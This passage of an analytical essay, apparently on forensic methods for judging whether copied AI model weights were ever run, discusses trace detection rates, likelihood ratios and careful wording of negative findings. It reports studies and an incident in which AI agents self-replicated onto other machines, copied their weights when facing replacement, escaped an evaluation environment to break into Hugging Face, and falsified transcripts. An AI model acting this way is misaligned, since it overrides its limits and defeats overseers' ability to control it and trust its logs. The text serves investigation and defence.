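| llama.cpp, with the prompt in the launch command | All | The command history has no answers |
| llama.cpp, in interactive mode | None | The prompts existed only in memory |

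These results measure how often prompts are recovered, but an investigator who wants to know whether the model ran needs the rate for the launch, which can be very different. In llama.cpp's interactive mode, the user starts the program with one command and then types prompts into it. The command history does not record the prompts, but it usually records the launch command, which Murtuza notes contains the path to the model file. So *d* can be zero for the prompts even when it is high for the launch.

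Ollama's history file has a similar gap. If another program sent every request through Ollama's interface, the file would be empty even after weeks of use. Ollama's server log is a better place to look, since it can record when the server started, when it loaded a model and which requests arrived. LM Studio's server logs also record models loading and unloading. Windows keeps Prefetch files, which record programs that have run and may show that someone started Ollama or LM Studio even if the program's own logs are gone.

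A result of ten out of ten does not show that *d* is 1, the value at which the likelihood ratio would be infinite. Even if the ten prompts were independent trials, a true recovery rate as low as 74% would produce a perfect score about one time in twenty, and at that rate the ratio is only about 4. The trials were not independent, because LM Studio saves a whole conversation in one file, so an examiner who recovers one prompt will normally recover all ten. The test is closer to a single trial for each combination of program and system.

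In *LangurTrace*, Jeong, Lee and Park (2025) tested more programs, but only on Windows 11. They repeated each kind of action at least 50 times in each of Ollama, LM Studio, Chatbox, Msty, Jan and GPT4All. They then wrote a tool, also called LangurTrace, that collects the traces automatically. It recovered every item in their test set that the user had not deleted through the program.

Their most useful example of a trace left by a launch is an extract from Ollama's server log that records a model being loaded, with its name and file path. The log also gives the network address each request came from. Requests normally come from the machine running Ollama, so any other address would point the investigator to a second machine.

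The two studies give different locations for this log. Murtuza lists it under `.ollama/logs` in the user's home directory, but Jeong and colleagues found it in the local application data folder on Windows. An investigator who checked only one location could wrongly report that the log did not exist. Software versions matter for the same reason. Murtuza gives LM Studio's version as 0.3.24, but the installer files listed beside it have 0.2.22 in their names, so it isn't entirely clear which version the results describe.

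Neither study covers servers or clusters, where a model of 60 billion parameters would most likely run, and neither tested vLLM or SGLang. Murtuza excluded shared servers and cloud systems and only partly examined containers. Jeong and colleagues expect their findings to hold for organisations that use the same programs in similar ways, but they did not test this. They also warn that the findings may not apply where many people share one central service.

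For those engines, the investigator has to estimate *d* by experiment. One way is to run the same version on a comparable machine with the same log settings, leave the machine in ordinary use for nine days, then take an image and search it exactly as in the real case. If 18 of 20 such trials produce a recognisable trace, *d* is about 0.9. The person searching should not know which images come from machines that ran the model, since a trace is easier to find when one knows it is there.

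### How often copied weights became a working model

The likelihood ratio has to be applied to a prior probability that the model ran, and no one has published how often copied weights end up running in real incidents. The nearest figures come from Palisade Research's experiment, in which AI agents installed models on a second machine. Air and colleagues recorded how far each run got, so one can calculate how many of the runs in which weights reached the second machine ended with a model that answered requests.

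The last column below shows what an investigator would conclude from each starting point after a search with *d* = 0.9 that found nothing.

| Agent | Weights obtained | Server started | Model answered | Share that answered | Chance that it ran, if no trace appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32 | 26 | 6 | 19% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 29 | 12 | 12 | 41% | 7% |
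| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 | 16 | 16 | 59% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 35 | 34 | 29 | 83% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, first machine attacked | 9 | 9 | 9 | 100% | 100% |

Of the 32 copies that Opus 4.5 made, 6 answered and 26 did not. With *d* = 0.9, nine-tenths of the 6 would leave a trace, so on average 0.6 would not. That makes 26.6 copies without a trace, of which 0.6 ran, so a clean search leaves about a 2% chance that the copy ran. Opus 4.6 made 29 copies that worked and 6 that never did. On average, 2.9 of the 29 would leave no trace, so the same clean search leaves a chance of 2.9 out of 8.9, or 33%.

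The first and last rows show certainties that 20 and 9 runs cannot support. A standard correction for small samples, Laplace's rule of succession, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, so nine out of nine becomes 10 out of 11. One of the 10 working copies and the single failed copy would leave no trace, so if no trace is found, the chance that the model ran is 50%. For GPT-5, the corrected result is about 0.5%.

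These rates illustrate the method and are not rates for real incidents. The researchers told the agents to get a model running on the second machine, and one prompt forbade them to stop until it worked. The machines the agents attacked had suitable GPUs and enough disk space, and the weights were complete. In the invented case, the server has no GPU, three shards are missing, and nobody knows why the person copied the files. Someone who meant to sell them might never have tried to run them.

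In other ways the experiment may understate the risk. According to Air and colleagues, runs that failed late usually did so because a transfer timed out or the agent filled its context window, the amount of text it can work with at once. Neither would stop a person who had nine days and could start again. If each attempt had a 19% chance of success and the attempts were independent, at least one of five would succeed 65% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because the same obstacle may defeat all five, but the rate for a single attempt still understates a persistent person's chance of success.

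The starting point also goes out of date quickly. The share of copies that became working models rose from 19% with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, to 83% with Opus 4.6, released three months later in February 2026. An investigator who suspects that an AI agent made the copy should find out which model the agent used before choosing a figure.

Opus 4.5 launched the server in 26 runs (see the column for started servers), but the model answered in only 6 of them (23%), so a trace of a server starting would be weak evidence of a working model in that group. For Opus 4.6, the model answered in 85% of the runs where the server started. When an investigator estimates *d*, the trace and the claim must therefore concern the same stage.

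### Would anyone notice 100 GB?

Some security experts argue that an organisation would notice anyone moving a large model across its network. If so, the absence of an alarm would count heavily against a transfer. Responding to Palisade's experiment, Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist quoted by Futurism, compared sending 100 GB through a company's network for each newly hacked machine to walking through a china shop swinging a ball and chain. He added that the results might look far less alarming in a company with even a medium level of monitoring. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, other experts say that moving hundreds of gigabytes would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic on a monitored network.

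Air and colleagues anticipated this objection in their study. They agree that large transfers, unusual GPU use and new vLLM processes are detectable in principle, but point out that such transfers and servers are routine in organisations that do machine learning. Their agents also moved the weights in several ways, including three common copying tools and downloads from Hugging Face, so a rule that detects one method would miss the others. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas the security company Mandiant put the median time for a company to detect an intrusion at 10 days.

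Both sides can be right, because they have different networks in mind. A 105 GB transfer stands out in an office where a computer normally sends 2 GB a day, but not in a cluster that loads 120 GB checkpoints every hour. Suppose the probability that someone would notice the transfer is 0.9 in the office and 0.2 in the cluster. The absence of an alarm then favours "no transfer" by 10 to 1 in the office but by only 1.25 to 1 in the cluster.

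Mandiant's figure suggests that *d* is low for the first few days, even in an ordinary company. The investigator in the invented case took the image on day nine. If the 10-day median applied to this kind of transfer, fewer than half of the alarms would have come by then, so *d* would be below 0.5 and the likelihood ratio below 2. The figure covers intrusions in general, though, and a large transfer may be easier to notice than most.

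In the invented case, someone moved 105 GB onto the storage server when making the copy, and that transfer also tests the alarm. If nobody noticed it at the time, the investigator has little reason to assume anyone would have noticed a second transfer of the same size.

O'Reilly's argument concerns whether someone would notice a transfer as it happens. An investigator who later searches complete network records has a better chance of finding it, even in a busy cluster, because the search can start from one server, a known period and an expected volume. Comparing large transfers with the cluster's scheduled jobs may then reveal one that nobody can explain. For this search, *d* can be high even where an alarm was unlikely, so a report should specify whether it relies on the absence of an alarm or on a search of the records.

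The argument also weakens as models get smaller. In research on replication across household devices such as Android TV boxes, Zhou and Freeman report that a 9-billion-parameter model got inference running on 8 of the 9 types of hardware they tested. At 4 bits per weight, a model of that size fills about 4.5 GB, roughly as much as a long high-definition film. Few companies would investigate a transfer of that size, so the absence of an alarm would be very weak evidence against such a model having run.

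### Several missing traces with one cause

Investigators usually look for more than one trace. Suppose they look for an engine's log, a command history and a download cache, each with *d* = 0.9, and find none of them. Multiplying the three ratios gives 10 × 10 × 10, or 1,000 to 1 against the model having run. This is correct only if, when a model has run, the traces go missing independently of one another.

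Often they share a cause. Many engines run inside a container, and deleting the container normally deletes every file that exists only inside it. Suppose that someone deletes the container after 8% of runs, and that in the remaining runs each trace is missing about 2% of the time for reasons of its own. Each trace then still has a *d* of about 0.9. But the probability that all three are missing after a run is

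0.08 + 0.92 × 0.02³ ≈ 0.08

so the ratio is 1/0.08, or 12.5. The second and third missing traces have raised it from 10 to 12.5, not to 1,000. Even a hundred missing traces from the same container could not take it above 12.5.

In many clusters, the software deletes each container automatically when its job ends. If that happens after 90% of runs, the ratio cannot exceed about 1.1, and an absence of files from the container is very weak evidence that the model never ran. The investigator should therefore find out how the organisation handles containers before treating missing files as evidence. Some data may also be stored outside the container. Murtuza notes that when Ollama runs in a container, its data directory is mapped to a folder on the host machine, which can remain after the container is deleted.

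An investigator should combine missing traces one at a time, first estimating the probability that the first trace would be missing if the model had run, then the probability that the second would be missing if the model had run and the first trace was already missing. Multiplying these probabilities gives the chance that both would be missing after a run, and dividing 1 by the result gives the combined ratio.

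Jeong and colleagues provide some evidence about which traces disappear together. They deleted half of the models and conversations through each program's own menus, then tried to recover the records.

| Program | Records of deleted models recovered | Deleted conversations recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Ollama | 5 of 5 | Not applicable |
| Chatbox | Not applicable | 29 of 50 |
| LM Studio | 5 of 5 | 0 of 50 |
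| Msty | 5 of 5 | 0 of 50 |
| Jan | 5 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| GPT4All | 0 of 5 | 0 of 50 |

LM Studio keeps its download history in a separate file, which remains when a user deletes a conversation or a model. If an examiner finds neither conversations nor a download history, the missing history is further evidence against the model having run, because deleting the conversations would not have removed it. This applies only to models downloaded through LM Studio, not to files copied onto the disk by hand. With GPT4All, a user who deleted both the model and the conversations would leave neither record for this tool to find, so the absence of the second record adds much less to the absence of the first.

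These figures are lower limits on what an examiner could recover, because Jeong and colleagues did not examine older disk snapshots or the contents of memory. But they also did not report what happens when someone removes a whole program or resets the machine, which could destroy records that survive ordinary deletion.

Combining records is most useful when they are kept in different places and controlled by different people. Suppose the investigator in the container example also searches the router's traffic records, which would have a 0.8 probability of showing a run whether or not anyone deleted the container. Finding nothing there multiplies the ratio by 5, from 12.5 to about 62, which is far more than another missing file from the container would add.

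A mistake by the investigator can also make several searches fail for the same reason. Someone might search the engine's log, the command history and the storage log for the names of the 24 shards and find nothing. If the engine had loaded a compressed version of the model stored in one file, all three searches would miss the run, even if every log were complete.

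## What must be shown before "impossible" is justified rather than "improbable"?

No matter how many searches find no trace, the model may still have run. To report that a replica could not have run, an investigator must instead build an argument from what a replica requires.

### The form of the claim

A valid impossibility claim has three premises:

1. Every replica of this model needs a certain thing.
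2. A given list contains every machine that could have run a replica, or part of one, during the period.
3. At no moment in the period did any machine on the list have access to that thing.

If all three premises are true, no replica ran, and the reasoning doesn't involve probability. If machines can pool a resource, such as memory, the last premise has to cover the total across machines, not each machine separately.

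The report in the invented case falls short on every premise. It relies partly on the missing GPU, which a replica does not need, and it covers only one machine at one moment in nine days. Its only promising evidence is the absence of three shards, because a complete replica needs them.

Most other candidates fail on the first premise because someone can rebuild an index or a configuration file, install an inference engine and later remove it, or read weights from disk when memory runs out. The weights are the best candidate because no software can reproduce a trained model's outputs without them, and nobody knows how to calculate 7.5 billion missing weights from the remaining ones. The investigator still has to decide whether a compressed, reduced or slightly older version would count as a replica, because each needs different files.

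### Why a list of unlikely routes is not enough

Suppose an investigator thinks of five routes and gives each a 1% chance that someone took it. The chance that someone took at least one is up to 5%. If better records cut each figure to 0.1%, that chance falls to at most 0.5%. It reaches zero only if every route's chance is zero, and it leaves out any route the investigator didn't think of.

Someone needs only one route to run the model, so multiplying the five figures gives the wrong probability. Their product, one in ten billion, is the chance that someone took all five routes, assuming the routes are independent. Multiplication is correct for the steps within a route. If a route needs a working key (10%), then an open connection (20%), then a machine with enough memory (50%), its chance is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 1%.

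A total probability of 0.5% across the five routes may be low enough for a reader's purposes, but it only justifies "improbable", because each route was possible.

### Three meanings of "impossible"

**Impossible in principle** means that no machine could do it, however powerful. A folder of 24 pointer files totalling 3 KB contains about 24,000 bits. The invented model needs 240 billion bits even at 4 bits per weight, so the folder cannot contain the model. Only a mistake in the reasoning could overturn this. (The pointers could still tell someone which files to download.)

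**Impossible with the means available** depends on a complete list of machines, connections and people. If the only machine with enough memory was connected to the network for 60 seconds at 1 gigabit per second, it could have received at most 7.5 GB, a quarter of the invented model's 4-bit version. The claim would fail if the list left out a USB disk that could have carried the rest.

**Not shown to have happened** means that the investigator looked and found nothing, so one newly discovered log could change the answer.

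In the invented case, the evidence shows only that nobody had found a run, but "could never have been run" sounds like a claim that a run was impossible in principle.

### Cases in which the claim holds

An impossibility claim is easiest to establish when the copied files were never real weights. Researchers create such files to test whether an AI agent would try to copy itself. In *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming*, Meinke and colleagues (2024) let agents find documents about their planned replacement and a folder that appeared to hold their weights, and some agents copied the files to another server. The paper describes these files as what the models believed to be their weights. Several of the models were proprietary and available to outside researchers only through the developer's interface, so the real weights were not there to copy. In the system card, the report it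 published with Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic also describes as fictional the opportunities it gave that model to copy its weights.

In such a case, the proof depends on where the file came from. If the test's designers kept the script that generated the file and any random seed, an investigator can rerun it and compare hashes. A match shows the file contains only what the script put there. Loading the file and getting gibberish is weaker evidence, because a difference file would also produce gibberish. Even a match covers only these files, and the real model may be running elsewhere.

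The proof should not rest on the isolation of the test environment. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation reached the internet through a flaw in an internal software store and broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to OpenAI's technical report that August. Agents that get out can obtain real weights elsewhere, though this would not turn a stand-in file into a model.

The claim can also hold for a private model whose missing shards existed nowhere else. In another hypothetical case, a developer's cluster loses power while saving a newly trained model. Twenty-one shards have reached the disk, but the other three were only in memory and are lost, so nobody can ever run exactly that model. Proving this requires the save log and evidence that no other machine had received the final weights. But the developer probably has a version from a few hours earlier, and the corresponding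 shards from that version could replace the missing three almost perfectly. To rule out that near-replica, the investigator also needs the earlier version's access records.

More often the missing blocks exist somewhere, and the proof depends on an inventory of every copy. Even the company that made the model can get this inventory wrong. OpenAI writes that by July 23 staff had reported shutting down all workloads using the family of research models involved in the incident, and that the weights were locked down. It then identified another checkpoint from the same family, which had little traffic, and shut it down on July 29. An investigator who receives a list of "all copies" should therefore ask how the developer compiled it and whether anyone searched for copies not on it.

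### The chance that the argument is wrong

A sound-looking proof can contain a mistake that nobody has noticed. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that an expert who calculates the probability of an event really gives its probability on the assumption that the expert's argument is sound. To get the probability of the event itself, they use this formula:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

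X means that a replica ran, and A means that the investigator's argument is sound. P(X | A) is the probability that a replica ran if the argument is sound.

Suppose that the chance of a replica having run is one in a million if the argument is sound. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 10% chance that a replica ran. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.10 × 0.01 ≈ 0.001

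or about one in a thousand. Almost all of this comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the investigator had argued that a run was completely impossible, P(X | A) would be zero and the result would still be one in a thousand.

According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake in the underlying physics or the calculation is far greater than that, so no one can really be that confident that it wouldn't.

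A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all were scrutinized as closely as those in the top journals. They treat the retraction rate as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, since many mistakes never lead to a retraction. They also cite hospital studies in which 1–2% of drug doses were wrong, although the staff had strong reasons to get them right. An investigator who writes a report in a week, without outside review, may well do worse than 1%. If the chance of a flaw is 5%, and there is a 30% chance that a replica ran given a flaw, the overall chance that one ran rises to 1.5%.

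Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculation, and the division helps an investigator decide what to check:

- **Theory** covers general facts about the software, such as whether an engine can produce the model's outputs without certain blocks.
- **Model** covers how those facts apply to the case, including the list of machines and the period that each log covers.
- **Calculation** covers the arithmetic, where confusing gigabits with gigabytes makes a transfer eight times too large or too small, and a wrong time zone can shift a log by hours.

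If the chances of an error in these three are 0.1%, 0.8% and 0.1%, the chance that all three are right is 0.999 × 0.992 × 0.999, or about 99%. Most of the remaining 1% comes from the model, so another day spent looking for machines missing from the list would help more than another day checking sums.

A separate argument can also reduce the doubt. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, both are flawed only once in 10,000 cases, and the chance that a replica ran falls to roughly one in 90,000. But the arguments may share a premise, such as a list of machines. If that premise accounts for half of each argument's 1%, the chance that a replica ran is still about one in 2,000.

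An investigator can still write that it was impossible for a replica to have run, given certain premises. That statement can be strictly true, but the report should separately address how far to trust the premises.

### What a failed attempt to load the copy proves

Investigators often try to load the copy themselves and fail. This shows that one team could not load the files with the software, machine and time it had.

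People who write safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use, have a similar problem with AI models. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes inability arguments, which hold that a system is safe because it cannot cause the harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) applies this to cyberattacks. The developer gives the model tasks that represent parts of a real attack, then argues from its failures that it could not carry out a real one. The strength of this argument depends on how hard the testers tried, because the model might have succeeded with better tools or more time.

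Whether a copied model can be run also depends heavily on who is trying. In Palisade Research's experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 usually failed to get an answer from complete weights, while Opus 4.6 usually succeeded. An investigator who relied on Opus 4.5's failures would have wrongly concluded that the weights could not be run.

An investigator can measure the team's ability with a control test. A colleague takes several complete public models of similar design and removes an eighth of the shards from each. To make the test fair, the colleague should give the team only the reduced copies that someone has already made to produce sensible text. If the team gets sensible text from nine out of ten, its failure with the real copy favours "nobody could use these files" by about 10 to 1. If it succeeds with only two out of ten, its failure is very weak evidence, favouring that conclusion by only 1.25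 to 1.

The reason for the failure matters too. If the engine could not find shard 22, rebuilding the index fixes the problem, but no change of software can supply trained weights that the file doesn't contain. Readers can't tell which kind of failure occurred if a report gives only the result.

Even a very thorough failure concerns only the files as found, whereas a single success refutes the claim that nobody could load them.

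### Scales for wording a conclusion

Forensic scientists have developed standard wording for findings that fall short of certainty. In 2015, the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes approved a guideline that bases conclusions on likelihood ratios and includes an example verbal scale. The Netherlands Forensic Institute's *European guideline for evaluative reporting in forensic science* (2015) describes this as part of an effort to get nearly sixty laboratories to use a common method. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic Science Activities* (2026) provides newer guidance for England and Wales, with a slightly different scale.

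| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI's example scale | Forensic Science Regulator's scale |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Weak support, or "slightly more probable" | "No more probable" |
| 20 | Moderate support, or "more probable" | "More probable" |
| 200 | Moderately strong support, or "appreciably more probable" | "Much more probable" |
| 2,000 | Strong support, or "much more probable" | "Very much more probable" |

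These phrases, like the ratios behind them, do not give the probability that either hypothesis is true. "Much more probable" means a ratio in the thousands on ENFSI's scale but in the hundreds on the Regulator's, so a report should name its scale and give the approximate ratio. The Regulator says a ratio above 1,000 is unlikely for a single observation unless the expert has a relevant, high-quality data set. No such data exist for copied models.

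Casey (2025), in *Handling Error and Uncertainty in Forensic Computing*, presents a scale specifically for digital evidence, the C-Scale. It grades how well the evidence fits a hypothesis and how hard the evidence would be to tamper with:

- **C0:** the evidence contradicts known facts.
- **C1:** the evidence is highly questionable.
- **C2:** there is only one source, and it is not difficult to tamper with.
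- **C3:** the sources are harder to tamper with, but there is too little evidence for a firm conclusion, or there are unexplained inconsistencies.
- **C4:** several independent sources agree and are much harder to tamper with.
- **C5:** the evidence is stronger still, with small uncertainties such as some lost data.
- **C6:** the evidence is tamper-proof or would reveal tampering, and is unquestionable.

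An editable log on the storage server would probably rate C2 as evidence that nobody loaded the copy. Matching records from the router and the storage provider might reach C4, but not if two of the nine days were missing, because that gap is more than a small uncertainty. The scale does not convert directly into likelihood ratios, though *Toward a unified methodology for preliminary digital evidence assessment* (AlBusaidi, Mat Kiah and Abdul Waha) combines it with Bayesian reasoning.

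None of these scales has a grade that simply means "impossible". ENFSI's guideline does not cover categorical conclusions. The Regulator allows a categorical opinion, which it defines as the judgement that one explanation is true and that the observations would be impossible under any alternative considered. The expert must present it as an opinion, not a fact, and indicate how uncertain it is. The Regulator recommends such opinions only for questions about the source of a material or item, but accepts that an expert may sometimes be able to exclude an activity. Whether two shards are identical is a question about source, but whether somebody ran a model is a question about activity, so a categorical answer to the latter is the exception.

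The most useful rule for a negative finding is to distinguish failing to find something from showing that it was absent. According to the Regulator, "I found none of the material" is a fact, but "None of the material was present" is not necessarily one. Casey applies the same rule to digital evidence. An examiner who writes that there were no communications between two people knows only that the extraction and analysis found none, so the sentence contains a hidden inference. Similarly, an examiner who writes "The model never ran" is inferring this from having found no evidence of a run.

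### Negative findings after the Hugging Face incident

The reports on the July 2026 incident describe a close parallel to a copied model that looks inert. OpenAI found that an agent had planted a container image, a package from which other machines start programs, in an internal store under a trusted name. OpenAI confirmed that the image was there, but "found no evidence that another workload pulled or executed the substituted image". This wording is good because it separates the image's presence from its use and does not treat a lack of evidence as proof that the image was never used.

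OpenAI is less cautious in the introduction, which states that the activity "had no impact on OpenAI's customer data, product functionality, or availability". This may well be true, but it is a claim about every customer record and needs evidence that covers them all. OpenAI makes an equally unqualified statement about Modal, a cloud company whose customer's container the agents had used, but attributes it to Modal, which is better placed to check. Hugging Face was more cautious. The Record reported that the company had found no evidence of tampering with its public models or datasets and was still assessing whether partner or customer data had been affected.

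Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, explain most fully what their findings cover. They worked from more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI supplied. They list the dates and subjects that were out of scope, acknowledge that their data missed a small fraction of the activity, and say they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

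Wijk and colleagues also found that agents had successfully falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. They say all the falsification they saw was small in scale, but they may have missed other cases. If an AI agent is suspected of copying a model, an investigator can't treat a log as complete without checking whether the agent was able to change it. A log that another organisation keeps on its own machines is safer to rely on.

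### How much certainty is reasonable?

A serious objection to demanding proof of impossibility is that someone can always imagine another route, such as a forgotten backup or an unknown accomplice. If an investigator has to exclude every route, they can never reach a negative finding, and every report ends with the same useless statement that a run can't be ruled out. Readers then learn to ignore that statement, even in cases where a run was quite likely.

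Forensic practice supports much of this objection. Casey tells examiners to "evaluate the observations, not imagined possibilities". ENFSI distinguishes the hypotheses an expert should evaluate from explanations that may be "speculative or fanciful". The Regulator lets an expert classify a substance without excluding undiscovered ones, provided that it reacts as expected in several independent tests and no other known substance reacts that way.

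To call a run impossible, an investigator needs to exclude only the routes that were open. It is reasonable to count a route as open if someone can say, without contradicting the evidence, where the weights would have come from, what sort of machine could have run them and when. By this test, the investigator must exclude a run on a partner's copy with 110 days of missing logs, but need not exclude the possibility that a stranger independently trained a model with exactly the same 60 billion weights.

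The standard of proof should also rise with the stakes. Ord and colleagues accept some remaining doubt if it is small enough relative to the possible harm. They consider an extra one-in-a-million chance of a billion deaths worth investigating, but not an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire. For a copied model, suppose further investigation would cost $50,000 and would prevent all the damage if a replica existed. If the chance that a replica exists is one in a thousand and it would cause $10 million of damage, the expected loss is $10,000, so it makes sense to stop. If it would cause $1 billion of damage, the expected loss is $1 million and the investigation should continue.

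*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that higher stakes should lower the bar for taking a risk seriously. It considers the objection that a large enough imagined disaster would then forbid almost anything, and replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That doesn't settle what to do when a probability really is tiny, as it may be once an investigator has excluded all the plausible routes. The investigator has to stop at some point, and should report where and why.

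The objection is right about when to stop investigating, but it doesn't justify writing "impossible". The stakes affect how long to investigate and what precautions to take, not what the evidence shows. Two investigators with the same evidence should therefore use the same wording, whether the model is a harmless chatbot or a dangerous one.

### Auditing the invented case

Suppose the investigator in the invented case now has the disk image from day nine and network flow records from day two onwards. The flow records show no large transfer to or from the server. Nobody has checked for USB devices or tested the 21 shards.

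The developer's inventory for the private variant, described earlier, has complete access logs for four of the five sets of weights, but the partner's logs are missing 110 days. The logs record only ordinary use and the copying, in which one account read 21 of the 24 files.

| Route | Open-weight model | Private model |
|---|---|---|
| Someone ran the 21 shards without the rest | Open, for a reduced model | Open, for a reduced model |
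| Someone added the three missing shards to the copy | Open: by network before day two, or by USB at any time | Open only if the shards came from the partner or a running instance |
| Someone used a complete set from elsewhere | Open, and strangers have almost certainly done so | Closed for the files in four sets; open for the partner's copy and for running instances |
| Another machine read the copy over the network | Open before day two; closed afterwards if the records cover every link | The same, but a complete replica also needs the three missing shards |
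| Several machines shared the work | Open | Open for a complete replica only if one of them could get the three missing shards |

Running instances appear in the private column because the developer's file logs would not show a transfer from one instance's GPU memory to another's.

For the open-weight model, no realistic amount of further work would justify "impossible". The investigator could write:

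> On day nine, the server held 21 of the 24 shards of a public model. We found no trace of an inference engine on its disk, and no large transfer to or from it after day two. Anyone could have downloaded the complete model, so these findings do not show whether the person who made the copy ran it on another machine.

For the private model, a complete replica needs the three missing shards, and the table leaves only two places where someone could have obtained them. The partner's copy is an improbable source, because anyone who could read it could have taken all 24 shards there and would have had little reason to copy 21 of them again. The investigator could therefore write:

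> The account that made this copy read only 21 of the model's 24 shards. To run the complete model outside the authorised instances, someone would have needed the other three, either from the partner's copy or from a running instance. We think it improbable that anyone obtained them, but we do not have the records to rule it out. We have not tested whether the 21 shards work as a reduced model.

Two more pieces of evidence could change that conclusion. The partner's delivery record might show that it received the weights only after the 110 days without logs. The records of the machines that serve the model might show that no running instance passed its weights to an unauthorised machine. The investigator could then make an impossibility claim:

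> No complete copy of this model could have run outside the authorised instances during the nine days if the developer's list of copies is complete and the access and transfer records are accurate. This conclusion does not cover a reduced model made from the 21 shards.
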